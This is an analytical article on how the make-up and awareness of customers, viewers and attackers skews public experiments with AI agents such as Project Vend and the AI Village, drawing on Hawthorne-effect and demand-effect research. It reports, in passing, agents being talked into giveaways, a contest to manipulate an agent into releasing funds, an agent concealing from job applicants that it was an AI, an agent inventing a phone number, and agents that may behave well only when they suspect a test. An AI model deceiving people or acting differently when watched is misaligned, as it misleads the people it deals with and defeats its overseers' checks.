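# Unrepresentative counterparties and observer effects in public experiments with AI agents

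## Public agent experiments and the people the agent deals with

In a public experiment with an AI agent, a company or research group gives the agent a practical job, such as running a shop or raising money for charity, and lets it deal with real people. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that has tools, a memory and a goal, and acts over many steps without a human approving each one. Most of the people who deal with the agent know they are taking part in an experiment, or can easily find out. Many of them work for the company that built the model, write about AI or follow it closely, and they may not treat the agent as they would an ordinary shopkeeper.

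The AI company Anthropic ran into this problem in the spring of 2025, when it let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers over Slack. Its customers were Anthropic's own staff. One of them jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and a run of orders for metal objects followed. Anthropic conceded in *Project Vend*, its report on the trial, that its employees are "not entirely typical customers" and that they tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it.

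Anthropic makes that concession in a list of things the agent did well, where it reports that Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It does not repeat the caveat later, when it describes how staff talked the agent into discounts. The caveat applies there at least as strongly, since the number of discounts a shopkeeper gives depends partly on how many customers haggle.

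A counterparty is anyone the agent deals with in the experiment, such as a customer, supplier, donor, job applicant, viewer or attacker. An ordinary customer wants the product or service and has no interest in the experiment, whereas an adversarial tester tries to make the agent fail, for fun, research, publicity or a prize. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. The target population is the counterparties an agent would meet in the deployment the experiment is meant to inform. Manipulability is how easily counterparties can talk an agent into acting against its instructions or its owner's interest. Any measurement of it therefore depends on both how readily the agent gives in and how skilled and persistent the counterparties are.

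### What the experiments are for

AI developers usually measure their models with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a computer can grade. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. A task defined precisely enough to grade automatically can also be trained for, so scores can exceed real ability. An agent can also fail a task it could otherwise do because it hits a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots). They recommend supplementing benchmarks with what they call open-world evaluations, which are long, messy tasks in real settings. Researchers run these once or a few times, then study the agent's logs closely. Such trials can give policymakers and companies early warning of what agents will soon do routinely.

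Andon Labs, an AI safety company, set up the office shop with Anthropic after building Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending business. The partners wanted to see how the simulation carried over to the physical world, and Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could work for days or weeks without human help. The organisers of the AI Village, a project in which several agents share a group chat and pursue goals such as fundraising, describe its events as "existence proofs", concrete examples of what agents can do when people leave them largely alone.

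Readers have mostly drawn conclusions about two other matters, manipulability and profit. After journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a later Claudius out of nearly all its stock, the newspaper presented the agents as a case study in how easily such software goes off track, in an article that To Vima republished. Futurism went further and cited the test as a response to anyone who still thought AI was ready to revolutionise the economy. Anthropic also judged its first shop as a business, and said it would not hire Claudius because the agent made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. But Anthropic also thought AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon, because better tools and models could fix many of the failures.

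The optimistic and pessimistic readings both generalize well beyond the people who used the shop. One case is enough to show that something can happen, and it hardly matters which customer supplied it. But whether an agent can make a profit from its customers, and how often they will take advantage of it, depend on averages that change when the customers change.

### Who the counterparties were

At Anthropic, the agent bought from and sold to insiders. Staff were the customers, and Andon Labs, which restocked the refrigerator, also played the wholesaler, though the agent had no indication of this. Anthropic later opened shops in New York and London because employees there felt left out, and few ordinary customers would want a vending machine for that reason. In the *Wall Street Journal* version, the newsroom replaced Anthropic's staff as the customers. Anthropic's red team had designed that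 test, and the reporter recalls agreeing to it because it sounded fun.

The group AI Digest has run the AI Village since April 2025. For the first few months, humans could talk to the agents in the agents' group chat, but the organisers closed it to humans partway through a merchandise-selling contest. Viewers could still follow the agents live and, according to the organisers, often served as the agents' audience and customers. The agents also sent unsolicited e-mails to strangers.

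Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public. One is Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by an agent named Luna, which has $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop's website advertises it as the city's first AI-owned boutique and mentions its appearance on the front page of the *New York Times*. A reporter who visited for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) called it part store and part social experiment. Luna did not, however, tell some job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's launch announcement. The two full-time workers it hired have less at stake than employees of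 a normal start-up shop, since Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Press accounts differ about the customers at the company's café in Stockholm, which an agent named Mona has managed since April 2026. Business Today (2026) reported that most guests order their coffee and leave without knowing that the manager is not human. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, described customers who were curious about the idea, some of whom spoke to Mona over a telephone in the café. Both accounts may be true of different guests.

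In two other cases, the counterparties set out to attack the agents. Freysa was an online contest in which players paid for each message they sent to try to persuade an agent to release a pool of cryptocurrency, which it had been ordered never to do. In *Agents of Chaos*, a red-teaming study, AI researchers probed agents that had e-mail accounts and control of their own computers.

| Experiment | Who the counterparties were | What they knew | What they stood to gain |
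|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend at Anthropic | Anthropic staff; Andon Labs as wholesaler | That it was their employer's trial | Snacks, unusual goods, discounts, amusement |
| Project Vend at the *Wall Street Journal* | Journalists in the newsroom | That it was a test of an AI shopkeeper | Free goods, fun, a story |
| AI Village | People in the chat (at first), viewers, strangers who received e-mails | Chat users and viewers knew; strangers may not have | Entertainment, a part in the project, merchandise |
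| Andon Market | Shoppers, job applicants, shop workers | Shoppers could learn it from the website or the press; some applicants did not know | Goods, a look at an AI-run shop, wages |
| Stockholm café | Café guests, baristas | Accounts of the guests differ | Coffee, a chat with the AI manager, wages |
| Freysa | Paying players on the internet | The rules and the prize | The pool of cryptocurrency |
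| *Agents of Chaos* | AI researchers | That they were probing agents for weaknesses | Research findings |

### How the trials compare with field experiments

Experimental economists classify experiments by differences of this kind. *Field Experiments* (Harrison and List, 2004) sorts them into four types, and *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) restates the scheme as three variables, each 0 or 1. S is 1 if the participants come from the target population for the research question. E is 1 if they act in their natural environment, with real goods and real stakes. A is 1 if they know that someone is studying them.

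A laboratory experiment (S = 0, E = 0, A = 1) studies a convenience sample, typically university students, in a setting the researcher has built. An artefactual field experiment (1, 0, 1) keeps the artificial setting but recruits from the market in question, such as farmers for a study of farmers' attitudes to risk. In a framed field experiment (1, 1, 1), people from that market handle real goods for real stakes and know they are being studied. Collins, in *Types of experiments*, gives the example of a sports-card show where List handed traders a mug or a bar of chocolate and offered them a swap. In a natural field experiment (1, 1, 0), people go about their daily business without knowing they are being studied.

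List's switches describe human subjects, but in an agent experiment the subject is the agent, and the humans are part of the conditions in which it works. The switches still matter because the agent's revenue and mistakes depend on what those humans do.

Project Vend has the real goods, real money and informed customers of a framed field experiment, but whether it qualifies as one depends on the question. For a company that wants to know how an agent would do running a shop for an AI developer's staff, Anthropic's employees are the target population and S is 1. For anyone who wants to know about shops in general, S is 0. The combination is then (0, 1, 1), meaning an unrepresentative group in a real setting, aware of the experiment, and none of the four types has it. The *Wall Street Journal* newsroom and the viewers who bought from the AI Village fit the same combination. Freysa and *Agents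 of Chaos* are closer to laboratory experiments, since their organisers built the setting for the contest or the attack. The cases that come closest to a natural field experiment are the guests in Stockholm who never learn who manages the café and Luna's uninformed job applicants.

In List's account, all four types count as experiments because the researcher randomly assigns who receives which treatment, and even these cases lack that random assignment. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, the Stockholm café is described as a "controlled experiment", but a single café under a single AI manager has no comparison group. The AI Village's organisers say their project is not a controlled experiment. Even with randomisation and secrecy, the results might not apply to other people. List points out that a retailer who runs a natural field experiment on customers in Atlanta in 2026 needs further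 argument to extend the findings to customers in Phoenix in 2030.

### The limitations that researchers report

People who run and study these trials have been open about many of the trials' weaknesses. Kapoor and colleagues list seven for open-world evaluations. Other groups cannot easily reproduce the runs. There are too few runs to rank one agent against another. A success under favourable conditions is weak evidence of reliability. Judging the output takes experts and time. Logs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so reviewers miss things. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved on its own. The internet changes, so a test repeated a year later runs under different conditions. An earlier essay version by Kapoor and colleagues lists all of these except the point about favourable conditions.

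Neither list covers who the counterparties are. The item on human help is the closest, but it concerns experimenters who step in when the agent gets stuck. A customer who buys out of curiosity, or a viewer who donates because an AI asked, also helps the agent, but that help would not appear in a log of interventions. The AI Village's organisers name four limitations of their project, among them that each model has only one running copy and that agents disturb one another's work. They don't list the counterparties as a limitation either, although they mention elsewhere in the same review that viewers act as customers.

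The mix of experiments in the field may explain the omission. In eight of the ten evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues describe in detail, the agent has nobody to sell to or raise money from. It does tasks such as writing a compiler, building a web browser or playing a Pokémon game. Only Project Vend and the AI Village depend on the goodwill or malice of customers and donors. A table comparing all ten lists the giveaways at Project Vend as a limitation of the agent, in the same column as a compiler's inefficient code. That is reasonable for the compiler, but a giveaway also depends on the customer, and the column covers only the agent's part.

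Kapoor and colleagues worry about observer effects on the agent. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may change their behaviour, so the team had to decide what to tell the agent in its own first trial, which was to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They told it about the test, and later suspected that this had encouraged it to invent a telephone number for Apple's form when it could have asked for one. The people in that trial did not pose the same problem. Apple's reviewers check submissions as their daily work, and the team informed Apple only once it had results to disclose. The same reviewers would have to deal with any later flood of apps made by agents, so they were also the population the team wanted to learn about.

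## The Hawthorne effect and related effects of knowing one is in a study

People who know they are in a study often behave differently because of it. Social scientists call this reactivity, but it is better known as the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago where workers supposedly produced more whenever researchers took an interest in them. Anyone who discounts the results of an AI-run office shop because its customers knew about the trial relies on some version of this idea. The evidence for the effect is weaker than its fame suggests, and the name covers several different reactions, which would push the shop's results in different directions.

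### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

Western Electric made telephone equipment for AT&T at its Hawthorne Works, where it employed about 35,000 people. In 1924 the National Research Council, with the company's agreement, began testing whether better lighting made workers there more productive. The experimenters chose three departments in which women assembled relays (telephone switches) and wound coils of wire, and recorded how much the women finished. During the first winter they varied the lighting in all three departments. From February 1926 they continued in only one. In the last phase they moved the women from that department to a room with blacked-out windows and lowered the light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4. They kept it at the lowest level for only one day. The factory's original lamps had provided 4 foot-candles.

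In the textbook account, output rose every time the researchers changed the lighting, and kept rising even when they returned to the original poor light. A second series of experiments, which lasted until 1932 and varied conditions such as rest breaks and working hours, seemed to confirm the pattern. The psychologist John French named the effect in 1953, in a passage that Jones (1992) quotes. By then people were repeating the story even though nobody had properly analysed the lighting data. Experts later came to believe that the data had been destroyed.

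Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, traced the records to a library in Milwaukee and an archive in Boston. Output rose to about 10 percent above its starting level in the first winter and fell back when the experiments stopped for the summer. This pattern fits the usual account of the Hawthorne effect, but the summer decline looks seasonal. In the second year, the two rooms that had left the experiment also became considerably more productive, and all three rooms slowed down together the following summer.

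The day of the week is an even simpler explanation for the supposed jump in output after each change of lighting. Staff altered the lamps on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so every change took effect on a Monday. Output rose just as sharply on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because the women produced very little on Saturdays.

Levitt and List found two weak signs of an effect. Output was 3 to 4 percent higher during the experiments than before they began, even after they adjusted for the weather, the day of the week and long-run trends. But this difference came mainly from comparing the room that stayed in the experiment with the two that left it, and it disappeared once they added finer controls for room, month and year. The women also responded slightly more to lamplight, which the experimenters controlled and announced, than to daylight, but a typical change in lamplight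 changed output by less than 1 percent. Levitt and List call the usual descriptions of the data "entirely fictional", though they leave open that some subtler effect existed. Jones had already concluded that the original studies contain little clear evidence of a Hawthorne effect, however broadly defined.

The Hawthorne legend survived because the people who told it didn't compare workers' output after a lighting change with output on Mondays without one, or in rooms where no experiment was running. Most accounts of AI shopkeepers also lack a comparison of this kind.

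### How large the effect is in later studies

People in other studies may react to being studied even if the Hawthorne workers hardly did. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies that set out to measure such an effect, all but one of them in the health sciences. Depending on the study, participants answered questions about their own behaviour, were watched, or simply knew that researchers were studying them. Twelve of the 19 studies produced statistically significant evidence of some kind of effect.

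For the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person voted, the pooled odds ratio was 1.17 (95 percent confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30), where 1 would mean no effect. If half of a group would do something when nobody was studying them, an odds ratio of 1.17 means that about 54 percent would do it when studied. The five randomised trials alone gave 1.06, with an interval that includes 1, so they are compatible with no effect. The eight studies of people who were under observation, or knew they were being studied, gave 1.21.

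McCambridge and colleagues warn against relying on the pooled figure because the studies differ so much in what they did to people and what they measured. They doubt there is a single effect to estimate, since how people respond to being studied seems to depend heavily on the task and the setting. They think the field needs new concepts after 60 years of using the Hawthorne label. They also suspect that researchers most often invoke the effect after the fact, to explain disappointing results.

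Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues ran a trial of posters and pamphlets for flu vaccination. Vaccination rose by about 3 percent both in the surgeries with posters and in those without, while it fell in the district as a whole. This unexpected result led to their review, *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (2022), which pooled 15 studies from primary care and similar settings. The overall odds ratio was 1.41, but it was 1.04 and not significant in the eight better studies, compared with 1.79 in the seven weaker ones. Much of the apparent effect may therefore come from poor design.

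Berkhout and colleagues define the Hawthorne effect as a mixture of four biases. The first is selection, which occurs because people who agree to join a study differ from those who decline. That definition is too broad to be useful for an AI shop. An employee who loves odd metal objects might order a tungsten cube from any shop that would get one, whether or not she knew about the experiment. Reactivity includes only behaviour that would change if she did not know about it.

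### Demand, sabotage, evaluation, audiences and novelty

Suppose an AI agent sells drinks from an office refrigerator at $3 a can and takes orders by chat. Its instructions forbid discounts. A customer who always pays the marked price in other shops asks for a can at half price. Psychologists have proposed several different causes for this kind of behaviour.

In the narrow sense, a Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that comes merely from knowing that one is being observed. For example, a customer acts differently just because she knows that the organisers keep a record of sales. The definition doesn't specify how her behaviour changes, so she might haggle or pay more promptly than usual.

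For a demand effect to occur, a participant must also form a belief about what the researchers hope to find. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to its participants. They include rumours about the research, how researchers recruit participants, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Anyone who takes the same test twice, with some treatment in between, can guess that the researcher expects a change. Orne thought most participants wanted to be a "good subject", whose behaviour helps the study succeed, and mostly played this role without being aware of it.

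Orne had come to this view while looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. His team gave each participant some 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on every sheet, and took away the participant's watch. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. The team then told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next. People still carried on for hours, and explained afterwards that they thought it was an endurance test or something similar. In another demonstration, an experimenter asked acquaintances who had agreed to do a favour for five push-ups, and they asked why. People who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically responded to the same request by asking "Where?" Orne described this work as highly informal, with three or four people in each group, so it illustrates his idea more than it proves it.

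The customer at the refrigerator has a harder time than Orne's students did working out what would help the study. As a good subject, she will pay the full $3 if she believes the organisers want the shop to succeed, or haggle if she believes they want to find the agent's weak points. Orne expected no clear-cut effect when a study's purpose is ambiguous, because people will settle on different hypotheses about it. He also thought that when the researcher's wishes are too obvious, people may try so hard to be honest that they bias the result the opposite way.

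Some participants work out what the researcher wants and deliberately do the opposite. The psychologist Joseph Masling described this sabotage in 1966, and later writers have called such people negativistic subjects. *The experimental contract*, a report on three studies with 429 college students, suggests one motive. The students had definite ideas about how experimenters should behave, as if the two sides had a contract, and had ways of punishing an experimenter who broke it. A breach could also change their performance without any deliberate retaliation. In the office, someone who resents the company's interest in automating shops might fill the chat with false complaints to make the results worthless.

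A customer who tricks the agent into handing over free drinks may have the opposite aim to a saboteur, although their behaviour looks similar. A saboteur wants the study to fail, while this customer wants the agent to fail, which helps the organisers if they are looking for weaknesses.

Evaluation apprehension, a term from the psychologist Milton Rosenberg, is the worry that the researcher will judge one's abilities or character. It leads people to do whatever they think will make a good impression, regardless of what the researcher hopes to learn. The customer may pay the full price because she doesn't want the organisers to read the log and think she is stingy. In an office full of engineers, she may instead come up with a clever argument for a discount to avoid looking dull.

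An audience effect is a reaction to being watched by anyone, not only researchers. For example, a participant might ask for half price because colleagues who can read the chat will find it funny. The joke would have no point in a private message. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* reports an experiment that tried to separate this reaction from demand effects. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. The experimenter was present by design, so that participants would feel watched and think of their reputation. Almost all the participants said afterwards that they had not thought about what the experimenter wanted, and the few who guessed were wrong. Evidently, people can know that someone is watching without knowing the hypothesis.

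Last, the customer may haggle because she has never haggled with a machine. This would be a novelty effect, a reaction to something new, which can occur without a study or onlookers. It should fade as she gets used to the shop, whereas an audience effect can last as long as people are watching. McCambridge and colleagues note that some researchers stress novelty when they write about the Hawthorne effect, while many leave it out.

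### What happens when people know about a study

In *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, List (2006) measured how people react to knowing they are in a study. He compared a controlled laboratory experiment with a field experiment, using sports-card traders from the same market. In the laboratory, the traders behaved as theories of social preferences predict, caring about the other side's outcome as well as their own. In their usual market, they came close to pure self-interest. Much of the apparent goodwill that remained was concern for reputation. List reports that sellers who expected to deal with a buyer again supplied better quality, but only where the buyer could have a third party verify it.

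If this result carried over to Project Vend, customers who knew about the trial would treat the agent more fairly than ordinary customers would. The usual complaint about Project Vend is that they treated it less fairly. But the traders' surroundings differed between the laboratory and the market, as did their knowledge of being studied, so comparing the two does not show how much the knowledge alone mattered.

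Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, isolated the effect of knowing a study's purpose. They repeated five published political science experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, who gave over 28,000 responses. In one, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some saw a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Mummolo and Peterson also randomised what respondents were told about the purpose of the study. Some were told nothing, while others got a hint or an explicit statement of the hypothesis. In some versions, different groups were told opposite hypotheses. If people try to please researchers, those who know the hypothesis should produce results closer to it.

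Mummolo and Peterson told some survey respondents what the researchers expected to find, which on average did not shift answers in that direction. They then offered some respondents money to answer as expected. This sometimes changed the results, but made no detectable difference when all the experiments were pooled. Much of the sample came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs where workers depend on good ratings. Other researchers had expected demand effects, in which participants answer as they think the researchers want, to be especially strong there.

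One objection is that the respondents may not have read carefully enough to react. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, relays this argument from Gaurav Sood, who had studied the quality of Mechanical Turk responses. If he is right, the null result reflects the respondents' inattention, and engaged participants might react differently.

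A newer set of experiments partly answers that objection because the researchers checked whether participants had taken in what they were told. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) had 751 people divide a dollar with a stranger. They told one group that they expected people to give more than usual, another that they expected people to give less, and a third nothing. In the first group, 57 percent believed that the study predicted generous giving, compared with 14 percent of the group told nothing. Yet the first group gave an average of 35 cents and the group told nothing gave 32, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Accounting for participants' attentiveness did not change this result. Two further experiments, one on a moral dilemma and one on attitudes to groups, also found no detectable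 effect, bringing the total to 2,252 participants.

Woodley and colleagues also review evidence on when people do react. An earlier meta-analysis, mostly of students who took part in person, found a small average demand effect of about 0.21 standard deviations, with weaker effects online. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) also consider typical demand effects modest. However, when they told people outright that a certain choice would do the researchers a favour, behaviour moved by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations. A later team used the same wording in other tasks and found small, inconsistent effects. People can also act against what they think researchers want. In one study, regular players of violent video games played down their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to the games.

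These results suggest that knowing what a study is about changes little when people are anonymous, sit alone at a screen and have no stake in the answer. The office customer differs on every count. She may know the organisers. She cares about AI, perhaps as much as the players cared about their games, and if her first attempt at a discount fails, she can read the agent's reply and try again. The surveys therefore give little reason to think that she will behave normally, but they do make it doubtful that the word "experiment" changes her behaviour. Her colleagues, the free drinks and an explicit invitation to test the agent are more likely causes.

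### Who is the subject in an AI shop?

The Hawthorne researchers measured how much the women workers produced, so any reaction the women had to being studied directly affected the results. When an AI agent runs a shop as an experiment, the agent is the subject, and customers' reactions to the experiment affect the results indirectly, by changing what the agent has to deal with. If 100 customers each try an invented discount code, the agent has 100 chances to make a mistake that might seldom come up in a corner shop. It can respond to each code exactly as it would anywhere else and still lose far more money.

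Trials usually deal with reactivity by comparing two groups who both know they are in a study, so that a reaction that is the same in both drops out of the difference between them. A shop with one agent and one set of customers has no second group, so its takings include the full effect of the reaction.

The direction of the reaction also differs. The Hawthorne workers supposedly worked harder, researchers in the health sciences expect participants to behave more healthily, and Orne's students were absurdly obedient. In each case, people who know about a study are supposed to behave better by somebody's standard. But many people who know they are dealing with an experimental AI behave worse, at least towards the agent. Anthropic's employees, for example, probably would not have treated a human cashier as they treated Claudius.

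Orne's work suggests one possible reason why honest people are willing to lie to a shopkeeper when they know it is an AI agent being tested. He noticed that the phrase "This is an experiment" makes almost any request seem legitimate. In his laboratory, the researcher made the requests and the participants complied. In an AI shop, customers treat the experiment as permission to make requests of their own, and the agent, which its developers trained to be helpful, complies. This explanation stretches Orne's idea well beyond his evidence.

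Demand characteristics fit company staff best, often along with an audience effect. Anthropic's employees know that their employer wants to find out how its models fail, so someone who persuades the shop's AI agent to give away stock may be a good subject in Orne's sense. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* had even less need to guess what the researchers wanted, because Anthropic's red team had designed the test for their newsroom. They were more like people who were told they would be doing the researchers a favour than like survey respondents who read a hint.

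Novelty better explains the behaviour of AI Village viewers. Buying merchandise from an agent or giving to its fundraiser appeals to them because an AI is involved, whether or not they have a theory about what the organisers hope to show. While the group chat was open to the public, viewers who wrote in it also knew that other viewers could read their messages.

Prize hunters don't fit any of these concepts well. A Freysa player who paid to send the agent a message was trying to win money under published rules, and it makes little sense to ask what that player would have done without knowing about the contest. Selection and the prize explain the behaviour. Probably few people who attack agents resemble Masling's saboteur, since most have no quarrel with the people running the trial and some would be glad to appear in the write-up.

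### When the agent suspects a test

The agent can also react to being studied, a problem that AI researchers call evaluation awareness. This is closer to the Hawthorne effect, because the subject of the study is the one that may notice the observers.

Early in 2025, some agents in the AI Village occasionally took themselves for humans and planned to attend their own events in person. By the end of the year, agents more often assumed that they were in training or under evaluation. In the reasoning it writes before acting, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as "December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". The date was right, but the agents were using real websites and messaging real people. The organisers report such remarks as a change in how the agents describe themselves, and do not show that Gemini treated anyone differently because of this assumption.

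Kapoor and colleagues told their app-building agent about the test partly because they think it is increasingly futile to hide one from the most advanced models. The team publishes its plans, so a future agent could come across a description of its own evaluation while working on the task. Telling the agent also let them explain that it would lose marks for asking for help it did not need, but was free to hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They feared that without this explanation the agent might avoid asking for help even when it should, and so appear less capable than it was.

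Kapoor and colleagues base their main argument on the difference between capability, which is what a model can do, and alignment, which is whether it acts as its developers and users intend. An agent that gets an app into the App Store has shown that it can do so, even if it knew it was being tested. Good conduct is weaker evidence of alignment, because a model might behave well only while it believes someone is checking. The researchers therefore consider evaluation awareness most serious for tests of alignment.

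The argument is sound for a task like theirs. A shop's profit would also be real whatever the agent suspected, but it would still depend on who the customers were and what they knew.

Manipulability is closer to alignment, because it concerns whether the agent follows its instructions under pressure. Suspecting a test could make an agent either harder or easier to manipulate. If it thinks a plea for a free drink is part of a test, it might refuse more firmly than it would in an ordinary shop. If it concludes that the money and the customers are imaginary, it has less reason to protect either. The customers may themselves cause the suspicion, since repeated requests for tungsten cubes and invented discount codes are reasonable evidence that the shop is not an ordinary one.

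## How selection, awareness and incentives bias the results

An employee might try an invented discount code on an AI shopkeeper because she enjoys breaking software in general, because she knows that the shopkeeper is an AI and the shop an experiment, or because she could get a free drink for little effort. These reasons can bias the results by different amounts, and some of them would still apply if the agent ran an ordinary shop.

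Selection is about who takes part, awareness is about what they know, and incentives are about what they stand to gain or risk. A customer can be aware of three things: that she is dealing with an AI, that the shop is an experiment, and that other people will see what she does. In an office shop she usually knows all three, so researchers can't tell from the shop's records which of them affected her behavior. Better evidence comes from settings where one cause is present and the others are absent or the same for everyone.

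### Cases that isolate one cause

Selection can distort a result even when nobody behaves differently because of the study. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, give the example of cancer trials, which enrol too few African Americans even though they have a higher risk of many cancers. If a drug worked less well for them, the trial's average would be too optimistic for a clinic that treats many of them, whatever the patients knew about the trial or hoped to get from it.

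*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment that used only human players but labelled some of them as AI to their opponents, to isolate the effect of believing that one is dealing with an AI. Players did not know their own label, so they could not adapt their play to it. The 2,234 participants, all in the United States, played an online game in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could strike a deal that left out the third.

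In groups that contained both labels, players labelled as AIs earned about 18 percent less per round. Players who were labelled as humans and faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Everyone knew it was a study and was paid under the same rules, so neither fact can explain the gap. The gap showed no clear change over the ten rounds, so novelty is an unlikely explanation, although ten short rounds may be too few for novelty to wear off. *Machines vs. Humans* and *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* also report field experiments in which real sellers lost business by disclosing that a caller was a chatbot.

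*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) reports an experiment, involving no AI, that separates the effect of knowing you are being studied from the effect of knowing that others are watching. Before a Michigan primary election in August 2006, the researchers sent one of four letters to each of about 80,000 randomly chosen households, and none to another 99,999. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty and vote. The first said nothing more. The second added "YOU ARE BEING STUDIED!" but promised that the researchers would not contact the recipients or reveal whether they had voted. The third listed who in the household had voted in earlier elections and promised an updated list after this one. The fourth did the same for both the household and its neighbours.

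| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% |
| Civic duty, and researchers are studying you | 32.2% |
| Civic duty, and your household's record | 34.5% |
| Civic duty, and your neighbours' records too | 37.8% |

Telling people about the study raised turnout by 0.7 percentage points more than the plain appeal alone. Telling them that their neighbours would find out whether they voted raised it by 6.3 points more. Some of that increase may come from learning how often the neighbours vote, which the letter also told people. But the result fits the suspicion that a customer in an office cares more about colleagues reading the chat than about being told it is an experiment. The social pressure could easily work in a different direction there. Most people in Michigan would think better of a neighbour who votes, whereas colleagues in an AI company may think better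 of someone who gets a free tungsten cube out of the shopkeeper.

The effect of incentives is clearest when the same people are offered a different reward. Google pays outside researchers who report security flaws in its products, and in July 2024 it raised the rewards by up to 200 percent for the most serious kind. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that reports of high-value flaws increased afterwards. This was a comparison over time and not a randomised trial, so other changes that year may have contributed. Part of the increase came from veterans of the programme, who already knew that Google wanted reports and now had more reason to look for serious flaws. The higher rewards also attracted new top researchers. A prize can therefore bias a test of an AI agent both by making people try harder and by attracting people who are better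 at the task.

The estimate should include some of these influences. If a retail chain plans to put up a sign in each shop saying that an AI manages it, future customers will know this too, so the trial should include the effect of that knowledge on their behaviour. It should exclude the effect of knowing about an experiment, because the chain's shops won't be experiments. It should include the effect of an audience only if customers of the planned shops will have one. For example, customers of a vending machine at a railway station have no shared chat channel where they can applaud each other's tricks.

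### Results as a weighted average

Suppose that a shop's customers fall into types, such as ordinary customers and adversarial testers. Let w be a type's share of the customers in the experiment and y the average profit from a customer of that type. The average profit per customer is then

R = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ + …

with one term for each type. The formula also works for other outcomes, such as the number of discounts per customer.

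In a hypothetical shop, an AI agent makes a $2 profit on each ordinary customer and gives away goods that cost $30 to each adversarial tester. If 2 of 100 customers are testers, the shop makes 98 × $2 − 2 × $30 = $136. If 40 are testers, the shop loses $1,080 with the same agent and instructions. Each tester who replaces an ordinary customer lowers the profit by $32, so the shop breaks even when 2/32 of its customers, or 6.25 percent, are testers.

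The mix of customers can also reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose a second agent loses only $15 to each tester, half as much as the one above. With 40 testers it would still lose $480 overall, and so look worse than the weaker agent with 2 testers.

Either selection or awareness could have caused the $1,080 loss, and the accounts would be identical in both cases. The trial may have attracted 40 people who would test any AI they came across. Or it may have had the same 100 customers as a corner shop, 38 of whom would normally have paid but tried their luck once they heard about the experiment.

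A second formula separates these two explanations. Let v be a type's share of the target population, and z the average profit from that type in the real deployment. The experiment's error, added up over all types, is

R − R* = Σ(w − v)y + Σv(y − z)

where R* is the average profit in the deployment. The part with (w − v) is the error from having the wrong mix of people, which is selection. The part with (y − z) is the error from people who behave differently from how they would in the deployment, because of what they know or what they can gain. If the corner shop would have made $136, the total error is $1,216 per 100 customers. It is all selection if the 40 testers were testers to begin with, and all awareness if 38 of them only became testers because of the trial.

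### How a few jokers can distort an estimate

Research on teenagers shows that a share as small as two testers in a hundred can seriously distort results. Joseph Robinson-Cimpian, an education researcher, coined the term "mischievous responders" for young people who give false answers in surveys because they find it funny. His 2014 article, *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, used an online survey of more than 11,800 students at 22 high schools in Wisconsin.

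His method uses questions with rare answers that should have nothing to do with a student's sexual orientation, such as being blind or exceptionally tall. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys* explains that he chose ten such questions and counted each student's rare answers. More than 95 percent of the students gave fewer than two, while about 2 percent gave three or more. Among students who described themselves as heterosexual, 1.5 percent gave three or more, compared with 11.7 percent of those who described themselves as lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning (LGBQ).

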